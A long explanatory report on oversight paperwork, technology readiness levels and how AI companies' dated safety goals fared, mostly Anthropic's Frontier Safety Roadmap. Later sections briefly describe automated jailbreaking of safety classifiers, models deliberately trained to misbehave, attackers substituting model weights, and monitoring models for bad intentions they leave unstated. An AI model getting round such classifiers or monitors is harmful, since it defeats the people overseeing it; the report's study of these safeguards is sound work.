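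The second half of Campbell's law is about damage to the work itself. When one soldier takes the same course nine times, for himself and eight others, he wastes his time and the others learn nothing. The captain with the PowerPoint summaries complained that they took time away from planning his next mission.

Neither law explains why requirements accumulate, and neither fits the Nimrod case especially well. The 40 percent figure was a good warning, and no one had manipulated it. The people who approved the safety case had not read the reports carefully, if at all, so a better measure would not have helped them.

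### What the paperwork is good for

The best argument for paperwork is that weapon programs are expensive and risky, and their managers tend to be too optimistic. GAO accepts this. Written requirements force managers to set out a cost estimate or a test plan that others can challenge. The requirements also create a record and make particular people answerable for what they signed.

The record has clearly been useful after things went wrong. GAO could work out how the Navy had scored the frigate's design because the Navy kept data on each document. Haddon-Cave could single out ten people for serious criticism, from BAE's task leader to two former heads of the ministry's logistics organization. That would have been much harder if everyone had relied on conversations.

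Accountability beforehand was weaker. Three organizations were involved in the Nimrod safety case, but the extra signatures added almost nothing because the signers had not checked BAE's work. When 56 offices review a plan, each can easily assume that another has read the difficult part.

GAO says that costs and schedules did not improve significantly as oversight of weapons programs grew, which makes the added process harder to accept. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because nobody knows how the programs would have done with less oversight, and weapons may have become harder to build over the same decades.

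Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when properly used. He recommended that the ministry make them shorter, write them in-house and involve the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that authors would look for dangers instead of assuming safety. Haddon-Cave noted in a December 2009 statement that the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations.

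Some organizations use much leaner reviews. In a few classified programs that GAO examined, the program manager reported to one executive, who reported to a small board of senior officials. Specialists still reviewed the plan, but the milestone process generally took about two months. GAO also visited Boeing, Caterpillar, Cummins, Honda and Motorola Solutions. These companies wrote many of the same documents as the Pentagon, including test and manufacturing plans, but senior managers had to approve only a few of the most important ones. Several companies also held regular meetings between project staff and the people who would make the decision. At Motorola, the final meeting typically lasted about 30 minutes because the participants had already settled most of the problems.

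The main difference was therefore how many people stood between those who understood the project and those who decided on it. But GAO chose the five companies because they were known to be good at developing products, and their products are often simpler than weapons. Their managers also had a reason to report bad news early, because a failed product would hurt the company and often their own pay. The Pentagon has no such market pressure, and GAO concluded that it needs disciplined oversight instead. AI companies face market pressure, but it may not encourage candor about safety if most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

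The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to cut unnecessary reviews and test a simpler process. According to a later GAO update, the services adopted an electronic system meant to get comments on documents within 14 days, and the Army identified 17 percent of its documentation requirements that it could eliminate. Each service also chose one program to test a simpler process, with the Navy choosing the MQ-25 refueling drone. GAO marked both recommendations as implemented based on new policies and the three trials, before anyone could say whether they had led to better decisions. The trials were still running in September 2022.

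## How much can a readiness level or a target date tell you?

Senior officials rarely have time to read a program's files, so they rely on common summaries such as the readiness level and the target date. A readiness level records the most demanding kind of test that a technology has passed. It doesn't show how much work is left, and averaging the levels of several components can hide the one that will delay the rest. A target date can also mislead, because a plan can be likely to finish late even when each step is likely to finish on time.

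### The nine levels

A NASA researcher devised the first technology readiness scale, which had seven levels, in 1974. The Department of Defense endorsed the current nine-level version in 2001, two years after GAO recommended wider use of the scale. The department's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023) defines the levels for hardware roughly as follows.

| Level | What people have shown so far |
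|---|---|
| 1 | Scientists have observed and reported the basic principle |
| 2 | Someone has worked out a possible use, mostly on paper |
| 3 | Laboratory experiments support the key predictions for separate parts |
| 4 | The basic components work together in a laboratory, in rough form |
| 5 | The components work with realistic supporting equipment in a simulated environment |
| 6 | A prototype close to the final design works in a relevant environment |
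| 7 | A prototype works in the operational environment, such as in an aircraft or in space |
| 8 | The finished system has passed its tests under the expected conditions |
| 9 | The finished system has worked on real missions |

A readiness level describes only what has already happened, not how hard the next level will be to reach. An assessment may also leave out reliability, safety and ease of manufacture.

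GAO and the Pentagon differ on which readiness level is high enough. GAO wants a technology to reach at least level 6, and preferably 7, before a program starts developing a product around it. The Pentagon expects level 7 at Milestone C, when production begins.

### Where judgment comes in

Under GAO's 2020 guide, whose process the Pentagon adopted in 2023, a readiness assessment has five steps. First, the program manager drafts a plan and a team of independent experts reviews it. Next, they settle which technologies are critical. The experts then examine the test results and give each critical technology a level, or decline to if the tests were too unrealistic. They write a report that includes any disagreements. Finally, officials decide what to do about the immature technologies, such as allowing more time or switching to a proven alternative.

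A technology is critical if the system depends on it and it is new or used in a new way. Only technologies listed as critical get a readiness level, so omitting a doubtful one makes a program look better than rating it honestly would. In its 2015 assessment of the Columbia class submarine, a $126 billion program, the Navy failed to list several technologies that GAO considered critical. Programs can also omit technologies unintentionally. The Army missed some critical ones in its Crusader artillery system partly because it had worked with them for so long.

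At the Pentagon, the program manager proposes the list of critical technologies and, with superiors' approval, chooses the experts who assess them. The experts and a senior research office can recommend adding or removing technologies. Some organizations rate themselves. GAO notes that, according to the projects' own assessments, nine of the eleven major NASA projects that reported critical technologies in 2024 had reached readiness level 6 by their preliminary design review.

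The other difficult judgment is what counts as a relevant environment, which the Department of Defense calls "perhaps the most difficult characteristic to interpret". One definition in its guidebook is a test setting that simulates the most important and most stressing aspects of real use. Another is a set of stressing conditions that represent the "full spectrum" of intended uses. Assessors can accept tests across that whole spectrum, or tests of the important uses plus accepted analysis to cover the rest. Suppose a sensor has to work in the desert, at sea and in the Arctic. A team that tested it in all three places and a team that tested it only in the desert and used analysis for the other two could both report level 6.

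Ratings also go out of date. Experts told GAO that a rating stays valid for one to six months, depending on how fast the technology changes, so it can expire before a slow review ends. A level can also fall with more testing. On one weather satellite program, further tests showed that a technology was less mature than the contractor had thought.

### Do assessors agree, and do the levels predict delay?

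Little research has examined whether two people would give the same technology the same readiness level. Townes, in *A Generalized Technology Readiness Level Scale for Measuring Technology Maturity*, found no sign that anyone had established the reliability of NASA's scale. He wrote a modified version with clearer definitions and examples, and asked people with experience judging technologies to rate ten of them from short written summaries. Five people took part, and four rated all ten technologies twice, at least two weeks apart.

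Townes used a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The raters scored about 0 in the first round and 0.21 in the second. One technology received readiness levels of 9, 6, 3, 6 and 4. The raters were not especially consistent with their own earlier ratings either, scoring about 0.55 between rounds.

This pilot study was far too small to show how official teams perform. Unlike Townes's raters, those teams also see test data and talk to each other. Detailed criteria seem to help, since a readiness checklist adapted for health and social research scored 0.90. But a single readiness level from one assessor with a short brief is not very informative.

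There is better evidence that low readiness levels go with long delays. *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design* (Dubos, Saleh and Braun, 2007) compared the planned and actual length of 28 NASA programs. Programs that started at level 4 took an average of 78 percent longer than planned. The figure was 57 percent at level 5, 20 percent at level 6, 19 percent at level 7 and 7 percent at level 8.

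The steps between levels are not equal. The average delay was 37 percentage points lower at level 6 than at level 5, but only one point lower at level 7 than at level 6. There were only about six programs at each level, so the exact differences could be due to chance, but the overall trend fits earlier cases. Of four products GAO compared in 1999, the two that began with technologies at levels 2 to 5, a helicopter and an anti-tank weapon, ran 120 and 62 percent late. The two that began at level 6 or 8, a satellite and a car, were on time.

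For any single program, though, the readiness level is a poor predictor of delay. Dubos and colleagues found at least one program at every level that finished almost exactly on schedule, while the worst delays were roughly two and a half times the average for their level. By those figures, a four-year program starting at level 4 would finish about three years late on average, but might finish on time or nearly eight years late. The researchers recommended giving decision makers a curve showing the risk of each delay instead of a single date.

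### Why an average misleads

Readiness levels are *ordinal* numbers, like places in a race. They give the order but not the distances, so first place doesn't show whether the winner finished a second or an hour ahead. Averaging readiness levels treats all the steps between them as the same size.

Suppose a system has nine components at level 8 and one at level 3. The average is (9 × 8 + 3) ÷ 10 = 7.5, which suggests a system in its final tests. But the tenth component exists only as laboratory experiments, and nobody can use the system without it. The average would be misleading even if the steps between levels were equal, because one component's maturity can't make up for another's absence. GAO therefore assigns a group of technologies the level of its least mature member, which here is 3.

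Engineers have nonetheless tried to build better composite measures. In 2006 a laboratory at the Stevens Institute of Technology proposed the *system readiness level*, which combines the level of each technology with a level for how well each pair of technologies works together. The formula divides every level by nine, multiplies the technology values by the pair values, and averages the products to get one number between 0 and 1.

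*The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index* (Kujawski, 2010), presented at a defense industry conference, criticizes this index using an example with three technologies at levels 9, 6 and 6. The connection between the second and third is at level 7, but the one between the first and second is at level 1, the lowest. The system scores 0.52, which doesn't show where the bad connection is. Raising both of the weaker technologies to level 9 would increase the score to 0.69, even though the bad connection would be no better.

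Kujawski suggested two replacements that need no mathematics. One is a table of how many technologies and connections are at each level. The other is the lowest level in each group, here 6 for the technologies and 1 for the connections. The table is more informative, because the minimum is the same whether one component lags or ten do. In a later journal article, *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level* (2013), he called arithmetic on such data "meaningless", but conceded that the simpler alternatives also have limited usefulness. They do not estimate how long the remaining work will take or what it will cost.

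Brian Sauser, one of the index's developers, told Kujawski by email that it was working well for all of his customers. A decade later GAO described the method favorably and reported that several programs had used it successfully, but noted that it had a much shorter history than ordinary readiness assessments. User satisfaction doesn't resolve Kujawski's objection, because a manager could be pleased with a number that hides a bad connection until the connection fails.

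An average readiness level may be good enough to forecast how late programs of a certain kind tend to be. The NASA study found a strong trend using an average, weighting each component's level by its cost and rounding down. But an average is a bad basis for a gate, where the decision authority needs to know whether a particular system will work.

### The arithmetic of dates

Suppose a plan has five steps in sequence, each with an 80 percent chance of being on time, and delays are independent of one another. The chance that all five are on time is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. If a manager asked the five team leaders, each would say their step would probably be on time. For the whole plan to have an 80 percent chance, each step would need about a 96 percent chance.

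A product that needs several parallel tasks is less likely to be ready on time than any one of them. If three teams each have an independent 50 percent chance of finishing by June 1, and the product needs all three, the chance that it will be ready by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. A team that finishes early doesn't help, because it has to wait for the slowest. With 30 independent components, each 95 percent likely to be ready, the chance that all are ready is only 21 percent.

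A range conveys much more than a date. If a project has five sequential steps that each take four weeks when on time and ten when late, the usual plan would promise completion in 20 weeks. The middle column of this table gives the real chances if delays are independent, and the last column gives them if the steps are either all on time or all late.

| Finished within | Independent delays | All on time or all late |
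|---|---|---|
| 20 weeks | 33% | 80% |
| 26 weeks | 74% | 80% |
| 32 weeks | 94% | 80% |
| 50 weeks | 100% | 100% |

The last column is an extreme case of *correlation*, the tendency of delays to occur together. Real delays often share a cause, such as a late supplier, a budget freeze or one optimistic person who estimated every step. In the last column, correlation raises the chance of meeting the promised date from 33 to 80 percent. But it also raises the chance that all five steps run late, from about 1 in 3,000 if delays are independent to 1 in 5.

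When teams work in parallel, the chance that all of them finish on time depends on how their work is related. If three teams each have a 50 percent chance of being ready on June 1, and their chances are independent, the chance that all three are ready is 12.5 percent. It rises to 50 percent if the teams always succeed or fail together. It can fall below 12.5 percent if they compete for the same few engineers, so that one team's progress delays another.

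These probabilities need evidence behind them, because a made-up 80 percent is also false precision. The best evidence is usually the record of similar projects. In *Using Technology Readiness Levels to Predict the Future of Nuclear Weapons*, Metcalf, Schendt and Vera (2022) collected data on how long components of past US nuclear weapon programs took to move from one readiness level to the next. They used the data to simulate a new program many times, which produced a range of finishing dates.

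A typical modernization program has 30 to 50 major components, and it can't deliver its first weapon until every one has reached level 8. Metcalf and colleagues therefore simulate each component separately instead of averaging the levels, so that one slow part can delay the whole weapon. They acknowledge that contractors had applied the levels inconsistently, and that the levels don't capture other causes of delay, such as staff shortages or changed requirements.

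Giving officials the odds doesn't guarantee a sensible choice. The Air Force Secretary picked a satellite plan knowing it had a 3 percent chance of staying within its cost. But Congress and the public can judge such a choice only if someone publishes the odds along with the plan.

### Readiness scales for AI

Rating software is harder than rating hardware because, as GAO notes, software has no physical properties to measure. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2022), by Alexander Lavin and colleagues, tries to adapt the scale to machine learning. The adapted scale has ten levels, from 0 for first principles to 9 for deployment. At each level the developers fill in a short card describing the system, its data and its known weaknesses, and a panel reviews the work before it moves up. The scale also has "switchbacks", planned routes back to a lower level, because a deployed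 system may need new research when its data changes.

Each step up this scale means that a system has passed one more review, and the reviews cover different things. The step after level 5 is especially big because it commits an organization to turning research into a product. The raters usually belong to the organization building the system. The scale suits a system with a defined job, such as reading medical scans, better than a general-purpose model that millions of people use in ways nobody planned. For such a model, it is hard to say what the relevant environment would be. A high level shows only that a system is ready for use, and a model with a high level can still be very dangerous.

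RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) proposes a narrower scale, which rates how well a developer protects its model weights, the learned numbers that allow anyone who has them to run the model. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker the developer could probably stop. Level 1 should stop an amateur with a budget of about $1,000, level 2 a skilled individual with $10,000, level 3 a criminal group with $1 million, and level 4 a capable state spending $10 million. Level 5 should stop a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with a budget of up to $1 billion.

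Each step on RAND's scale has a fairly clear meaning, but the steps differ in size. The attacker's budget grows tenfold from level 1 to 2 and a hundredfold from level 2 to 3. A developer at "level 3 out of 5" is prepared for an attacker with less than 1 percent of the top attacker's budget. Averaging would be as misleading here as it is for weapons, because a thief needs only one way in and will look for the weakest. Anyone can use the scale, including a company rating itself, and the absence of a known theft doesn't prove the rating right.

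The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, grades whole companies in its AI Safety Index. A panel of outside experts grades them in six areas, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic averaged 2.67 on a four-point scale, OpenAI 2.31 and Google DeepMind 2.08. Anthropic and OpenAI both received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, although OpenAI's score was closer to Google DeepMind's than to Anthropic's.

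The averages also hide the result that matters most for extreme risks. None of the eight companies got better than a D for existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI far more capable than today's. A company can offset a low grade there with good marks for governance or information sharing. It can also raise its overall grade by publishing more, which is useful to outsiders but doesn't necessarily make the company safer.

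Graders can also disagree about how companies rank. In July 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit that scores companies' risk management, gave Meta 22 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent, while the institute's index put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. The two organizations were measuring somewhat different things, so both rankings could be right, but a two-point gap is weak evidence that Meta manages risk better.

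### Why people keep using coarse ratings

The best argument for a coarse scale is that people who can't follow the technical details still have to make decisions that depend on them. In 2010 GAO found that the Department of Energy had no standard way to describe the maturity of two technologies for cutting carbon emissions from coal plants. Congress was debating climate policy and couldn't easily find out how close either one was to working. GAO recommended a set of standard benchmarks. With even a rough level, a legislator could have known whether the department was talking about a laboratory experiment or a working plant.

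A shared scale also helps people resist pressure. If a program manager's superiors want to include an exciting new component, the manager can object that it is only at level 4, which is harder to dismiss than general unease. GAO's experts listed this as a benefit of formal assessments because managers are sometimes coerced into accepting immature technology.

A low rating does sometimes change a plan. In 2006 an assessment found that all four critical technologies on the Navy's P-8A patrol aircraft were immature. The program had mature backups for each and revised its list of critical technologies in response. The aircraft still went $1.2 billion over budget, and its contractors expected a delay of 7 to 14 months. GAO thought the assessment had probably exposed the risks early enough to limit the damage, though nobody could know what the original technologies would have cost.

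## What became of the safety goals to which AI companies gave dates?

AI companies have published dated safety goals since at least 2023, and many of the dates have passed. Anthropic's goals are the best documented because it keeps an archive of its old goals with their original wording. It met most of the goals that have come due, though some required little more than writing a document, and it retired its only dated goal on *alignment* (getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend) with part of the work undone. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve a much harder problem and dissolved the team working on it after ten months. Most companies that pledged to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 did so, but one published a draft that covered none of its existing models.

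### Anthropic's first eight goals

Anthropic introduced its Frontier Safety Roadmap in February 2026, along with a version of its framework that dropped an earlier commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. The first Roadmap had eight goals, with target dates from April 2026 to July 2027. Anthropic had closed five of them by October 19, 2026. Its archive, *Previous goals*, contains each version of the text. One of the five, the security "moonshots", became three pieces of work with separate outcomes.

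| What the goal first required | First target date | Changes | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshots: choose and begin one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | None | Anthropic had begun two by April 2 | Met in substance |
| Moonshot 1, Phase 1: an inventory of components for an extremely secure workplace, and a first analysis of costs and timelines | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30 | Anthropic called the goal "broadly achieved" | Revised with reasons, then largely met in substance |
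| Moonshot 2: a prototype of "provable inference" | September 30, 2026 | Renamed "inference verification" in October | Anthropic reported a working prototype | Met in substance, by a looser method |
| Data retention: an internal report, then a new goal or a notice that there would be none | April 1, 2026 | None | Report finished March 29; no new goal | Met in wording |
| Policy: a set of ambitious proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | None | Anthropic counted its Advanced AI Framework | Met in substance |
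| Constitution: training checks and tests of Claude's behavior | October 1, 2026 | Reworded July 10 | Retired October 19 | Partly met, then dropped |
| Red-teaming: an internal method that finds as many weaknesses as outside testers do | January 1, 2027 | None | Finished October 6, 2026 | Met in substance |

These verdicts are based mostly on Anthropic's own descriptions of its work. They also depend on counting only what each goal required by its date, not the larger project it was part of, which was often far more ambitious.

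### The security moonshots

The moonshots are research projects meant to protect Anthropic from the world's best-resourced attackers. The first deadline was easy to meet because Anthropic needed only to start one of the seven candidate projects it had listed, and to set further goals and dates for it.

One of the two projects Anthropic chose is a small mock-up of an AI company under extreme security, with isolated networks and strong physical protection. Anthropic wanted to see what its work would look like under those conditions and how much it would slow down. Only Phase 1, an inventory and a preliminary analysis, had a date. On May 5, ten days before it was due, Anthropic moved the date to September 30. It said it had shifted resources to "Leveling up across the board", an effort to fix many smaller security weaknesses, because this would do more for safety. It also said that early discussions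 had left it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

Anthropic therefore gave six months to a task that should have taken six weeks. Still, it announced the change before the deadline and named the work that would benefit. The new date also fell within the six months it had originally allowed for each moonshot to answer its main questions. Outsiders can't yet judge whether the trade was good, because the goal that received the resources isn't due until July 2027.

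In October, Anthropic wrote that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. It admitted that it had not focused on physical security controls, but those belonged to the wider project, and Phase 1 didn't require Anthropic to build anything. In some ways the company did more than it had to. It made the inventory, built prototype environments, ran real workloads in them to measure the lost productivity, and started putting some of the controls into production. Its work on the analysis of costs and timelines is less clear, because it mentioned only that it had explored the systems that would take longest to change.

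The wider project is unfinished, and its next stage has no public date. Anthropic plans to deploy "inference systems", the computers that run finished models, in isolated environments "in the near future". The work seems to have changed Anthropic's view of isolation. In May it doubted that isolated networks were practical any time soon, but by October it planned to isolate at least one part of its operations.

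The second moonshot deals with an attacker who secretly alters a model after training or substitutes another one. Anthropic promised a prototype of *provable inference*, a way to sign a model's outputs so they can be traced to a particular set of weights. In October, 19 days after the deadline, it reported a prototype that ran on its production systems and checked where outputs came from. While developing it, the company had begun signing all text passing between its internal systems and its models, and had caught one harmless glitch. It also renamed the work "inference verification" because "provable" suggested a narrower approach than the work needed.

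Renaming a goal while declaring it met is usually a bad sign. But here the original text stated the purpose, which was to verify reliably that outputs come from specific weights, and a mathematical proof is only one way to do that. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), published in November with researchers from several universities, presents a prototype of the stricter method called FlashProve, which produces cryptographic proofs that a given model wrote a given response. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. That is too high for any company to use the method on all its traffic, so Anthropic had a practical reason to accept a looser one. The looser method probably gives a weaker guarantee, because a signature shows which machine signed a message,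 and an attacker who controlled that machine could sign false outputs.

### The data retention report and the policy proposals

Anthropic promises some customers that it won't keep their data, which protects sensitive information but makes misuse harder to detect. In the summary of its data retention goal, Anthropic said it would analyze the problem and set new Roadmap goals based on the analysis. In the details below the summary, it promised only an internal report and, within six weeks of the report, either a new goal or an announcement that there would be none.

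Anthropic finished the report three days early and made its announcement on May 5, within the six weeks. It would not set a new goal. It said it had started a major project to improve data retention for certain future models, partly because of the report, and that other internal processes would keep the project moving.

The company therefore met every deadline in the details without doing what the summary had promised. This isn't necessarily checkbox compliance, because if the report did lead to a major project, it served its purpose, and another public goal might have added nothing. But the report is internal and the project has no public deadline, so outsiders can't tell whether anything came of the report.

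The policy goal is easier to check because its product was public. On July 8, a week after the target date, Anthropic said it considered the goal fulfilled by its Advanced AI Framework. The company had promised "ambitious" proposals, with requirements that would become stricter as the risk rose, until they resembled nuclear or financial regulation, but it had not defined what would count as ambitious enough.

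The framework concentrated on blocking or deterring the release of dangerous systems. By October, Anthropic had come to believe that governments might also need to act on the speed of AI development, and it added a dated goal to address this. Publishing a first version, finding a gap and setting a date for the next part is a sensible way to use milestones, although Anthropic took more than three months to replace the old policy goal.

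### The constitution goal

Claude's Constitution is Anthropic's public statement of how it wants its models to behave. Anthropic's related goal combined several commitments, all due on October 1, 2026. The company would keep the public text up to date and check a sample of its training data for serious conflicts with that text. It would test the models' behavior using both ordinary tests and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). It would also "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that the models were safe, which means trying hard to prove those arguments wrong.

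On July 10 Anthropic changed its deadline for updating the public text. The deadline had been 90 days after a relevant internal update, and it is now 90 days after Anthropic deploys a model trained on the updated text, whether internally or to the public. Suppose the company revises the document on January 1 and first deploys a model trained on the revision on June 1. The old rule would require it to publish the new text by April 1, and the new rule by August 30, five months later. Anthropic described the change as a clarification. The new rule has a reasonable basis, since a draft affects nobody until a model has been trained on it.

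On October 19, Anthropic retired the goal and explained how each part had gone. It had kept the Constitution current and used interpretability in the assessments for all its recent models. It had tried the check on training data, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. A recent repeat also found nothing.

Dropping a check that never finds problems can be good management, but finding none may mean either that the data is clean or that the check is too weak. A weak check is a real possibility here because the goal covered only conflicts that Claude itself could detect. Anthropic could test the check by adding known bad examples to the data and seeing whether it finds them. The company didn't say whether it had tried this.

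The red-teaming part is closer to a clear miss. Anthropic tested its arguments using "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, but "not as extensively as we had intended", and it gave no reason. In February it had been highly confident about the parts of this work that did not involve interpretability and only moderately confident about those that did, yet interpretability was one of the successes.

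Anthropic kept only the 90-day rule and gave the unfinished part no new date, although it had given the moonshot one. It said it wanted to spend more time thinking about which alignment goals are most effective. Of the four areas the Roadmap is supposed to cover (security, safeguards, alignment and policy), alignment is now the only one without a dated goal. The company still says it expects to have systematic alignment audits in place by the time AI can automate the work of top research teams, and it considers such automation plausible as soon as early 2027.

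### A goal with a test set in advance

The red-teaming goal worked best. Anthropic protects its models with classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers. It pays outsiders who find "jailbreaks", or ways to trick the filters. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that would match or exceed everything those outsiders could find together. The goal covered jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it would compare the two sets of findings in a report and judge whether the internal ones were "more substantial in aggregate".

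Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with bounties the company ran between April 20 and September 11. Across eight questions and three generations of Anthropic's classifiers, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months. Anthropic had been only moderately confident of success but finished almost three months early.

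The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic reported results only for its biological weapons classifiers. Beating the best single submission on each question is also not quite the same as beating everything hundreds of people found together. The 24 comparisons reuse the same eight questions, so they are weaker evidence than 24 independent comparisons would be. A better way to find holes makes the models safer only if someone then closes them, which the goal did not cover.

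Even so, anyone can compare the result with a standard that Anthropic wrote eight months earlier. That isn't possible for the data retention report, and it would be hard for the policy proposals.

### The change log and the problem of self-grading

Anthropic deserves a good deal of credit for its public record of changes, which has twelve dated entries from April 2 to October 19, 2026, most of them with reasons. One entry, from July, corrects a typing error in the Anthropic Roadmap of May 2026, which gave September 15 as the date for Phase 1 of the first moonshot, although the company had set September 30. Without the log, the correction would have looked like a quiet two-week delay. Anthropic also states how confident it is about many of its goals. Phrases like "moderate confidence" are vague, but they make the dates less falsely precise than bare deadlines.

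In early 2026, before any of the goals had come due, Williams and Freund objected that Anthropic would "effectively be grading its own homework". Anthropic's assessments since then have been fairly candid. It volunteered that it had neglected physical security and done less red-teaming than it intended, which a company that only wanted to look good would probably not have done. But both admissions came in updates that closed the relevant goal, and in neither case did anyone outside the company decide whether closing it was justified.

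Anthropic gives the unredacted Roadmap to all its full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Many people could therefore notice a false claim, though they might not say so publicly.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he argued that the company can change its goals whenever it likes, so outsiders have to trust it. He also pointed out that the new framework sets no conditions the company must meet before a release. One advantage of such loose goals is that a company has less reason to hide that it missed one, because the consequences are small. The Army officers who falsified their training reports did so because honest reports could damage their careers.

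Anthropic has also said that it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious because it "simply can't execute". Outsiders can't easily tell when it has weakened a goal for that reason. Anthropic explained the moonshot delay as a choice about priorities, which may well be true, but a company could describe almost any missed deadline that way.

### The goals still open

By late November 2026, Anthropic had recorded no outcomes for the goals due from December 15 onward. The first of these is a policy proposal on how governments can support embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company with deep access to its models and internal information. In October, Anthropic began giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

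Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has already outlined possible legislation on embedded evaluators and the pace of development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). For its December goal, Anthropic promised to explain how evaluators would be funded, what access they need and how to protect their independence. Readers can check whether the eventual proposal does so, which matters because Anthropic could be tempted to count an outline like Amodei's toward its policy goals.

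The other open goals vary in how easy they would be to fail:

- **January 1, 2027:** a system that investigates attacks with "minimal or no human involvement". Anthropic's initial efforts cover only possible cyberattacks on some of its products.
- **January 1, 2027:** "moving toward" an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company keeps central records of all its critical AI development and uses AI to search them for threats. Any progress at all would count as moving toward it.
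- **January 15, 2027:** a proposal on the pace of AI development, or an explanation of why Anthropic decided not to publish one. The company can miss this goal only by publishing neither.
- **July 1, 2027:** a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements. In October, Anthropic added data center security and platform security to the list, which makes the goal larger. It has not said what share counts as a strong majority.

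Better evidence may be coming for the "eyes on everything" goal. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a public measure of how well the company oversees the actions of its AI agents, and gives a first set of figures. If the company updates the figures in January, outsiders could at least see whether they have improved.

### OpenAI's four-year goal

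In July 2023, OpenAI announced that it would try, within four years, to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than humans. It created a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher roughly as capable as a human, then use large amounts of computing power to have it do much of the remaining work. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then.

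Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote on social media that safety had become a lower priority than products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received the promised 20 percent.

The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI has not technically missed its date. But the team that was supposed to meet it lasted ten months. The date also had little evidence behind it, because nobody had solved a problem like this one and there were no similar projects to base it on. OpenAI did acknowledge that it might not succeed.

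The promise of computing power was more useful than the date because people inside the company could tell within months whether the team was getting it. Nobody could say in 2024 whether the team was on course to solve alignment by 2027. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic similarly set a minimum level of staffing or investment for the goals in its Roadmap. The company has not added one to the public version.

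The announcement did have some results. Before the team closed, it published research on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and OpenAI started a $10 million grant program for outside researchers. It's hard to know how much of this depended on having a date, since a well-funded team with no deadline might have done the same work.

### Interpretability by 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

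In the same essay, he bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, an "MRI for AI", within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). This is compatible with the 2027 goal if that goal was about simpler models. But Amodei also thought that extremely capable AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and those were the systems he most wanted to inspect. For them, the goal was at least three years earlier than his own forecast. He seems to have based the date on when the tool would be needed, as managers do in a schedule-driven program.

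Amodei also didn't define "reliably" or "most". Nobody knows how many problems a model has, so nobody can calculate what share of them a method finds. Researchers can partly get around this by planting problems themselves. Amodei described an experiment in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams worked out what was wrong, some of them using interpretability tools. Anthropic could have turned this into exit criteria, such as planting 50 different flaws and requiring investigators to find 40. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, but such criteria would have made the goal testable.

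In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic described a change of direction. The team had historically tried to understand the mechanisms of AI models completely, by breaking them down into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for bad intentions they do not put into words. Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change: real incidents of model misbehavior needed investigation, and newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch less. Anthropic already uses some of the new tools to monitor its models in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

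If "by 2027" means by the start of the year, Anthropic has less than a month left and will almost certainly miss the goal. If it means by the end of 2027, the company has another year. Either way, the team has given up its old method more than the goal, since monitoring models for hidden misbehavior is a way of detecting problems. The goal is best described as revised with reasons, although the team changed its plans and not the goal's wording.

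Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year before Anthropic did, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). That two competing teams reached much the same conclusion suggests that full understanding was harder than researchers had hoped, and that Anthropic's change wasn't just an excuse for its delay.

### The Seoul deadline

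In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a few others joined later. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was supposed to define the level at which those risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below it. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

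The date clearly had an effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when the Seoul summit opened. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI published theirs in the days before the Paris summit or as it began. Six companies would hardly have chosen the same two weeks by chance, though some might have published eventually without a deadline. Other signatories, including the French company Mistral AI, had published nothing comparable by then.

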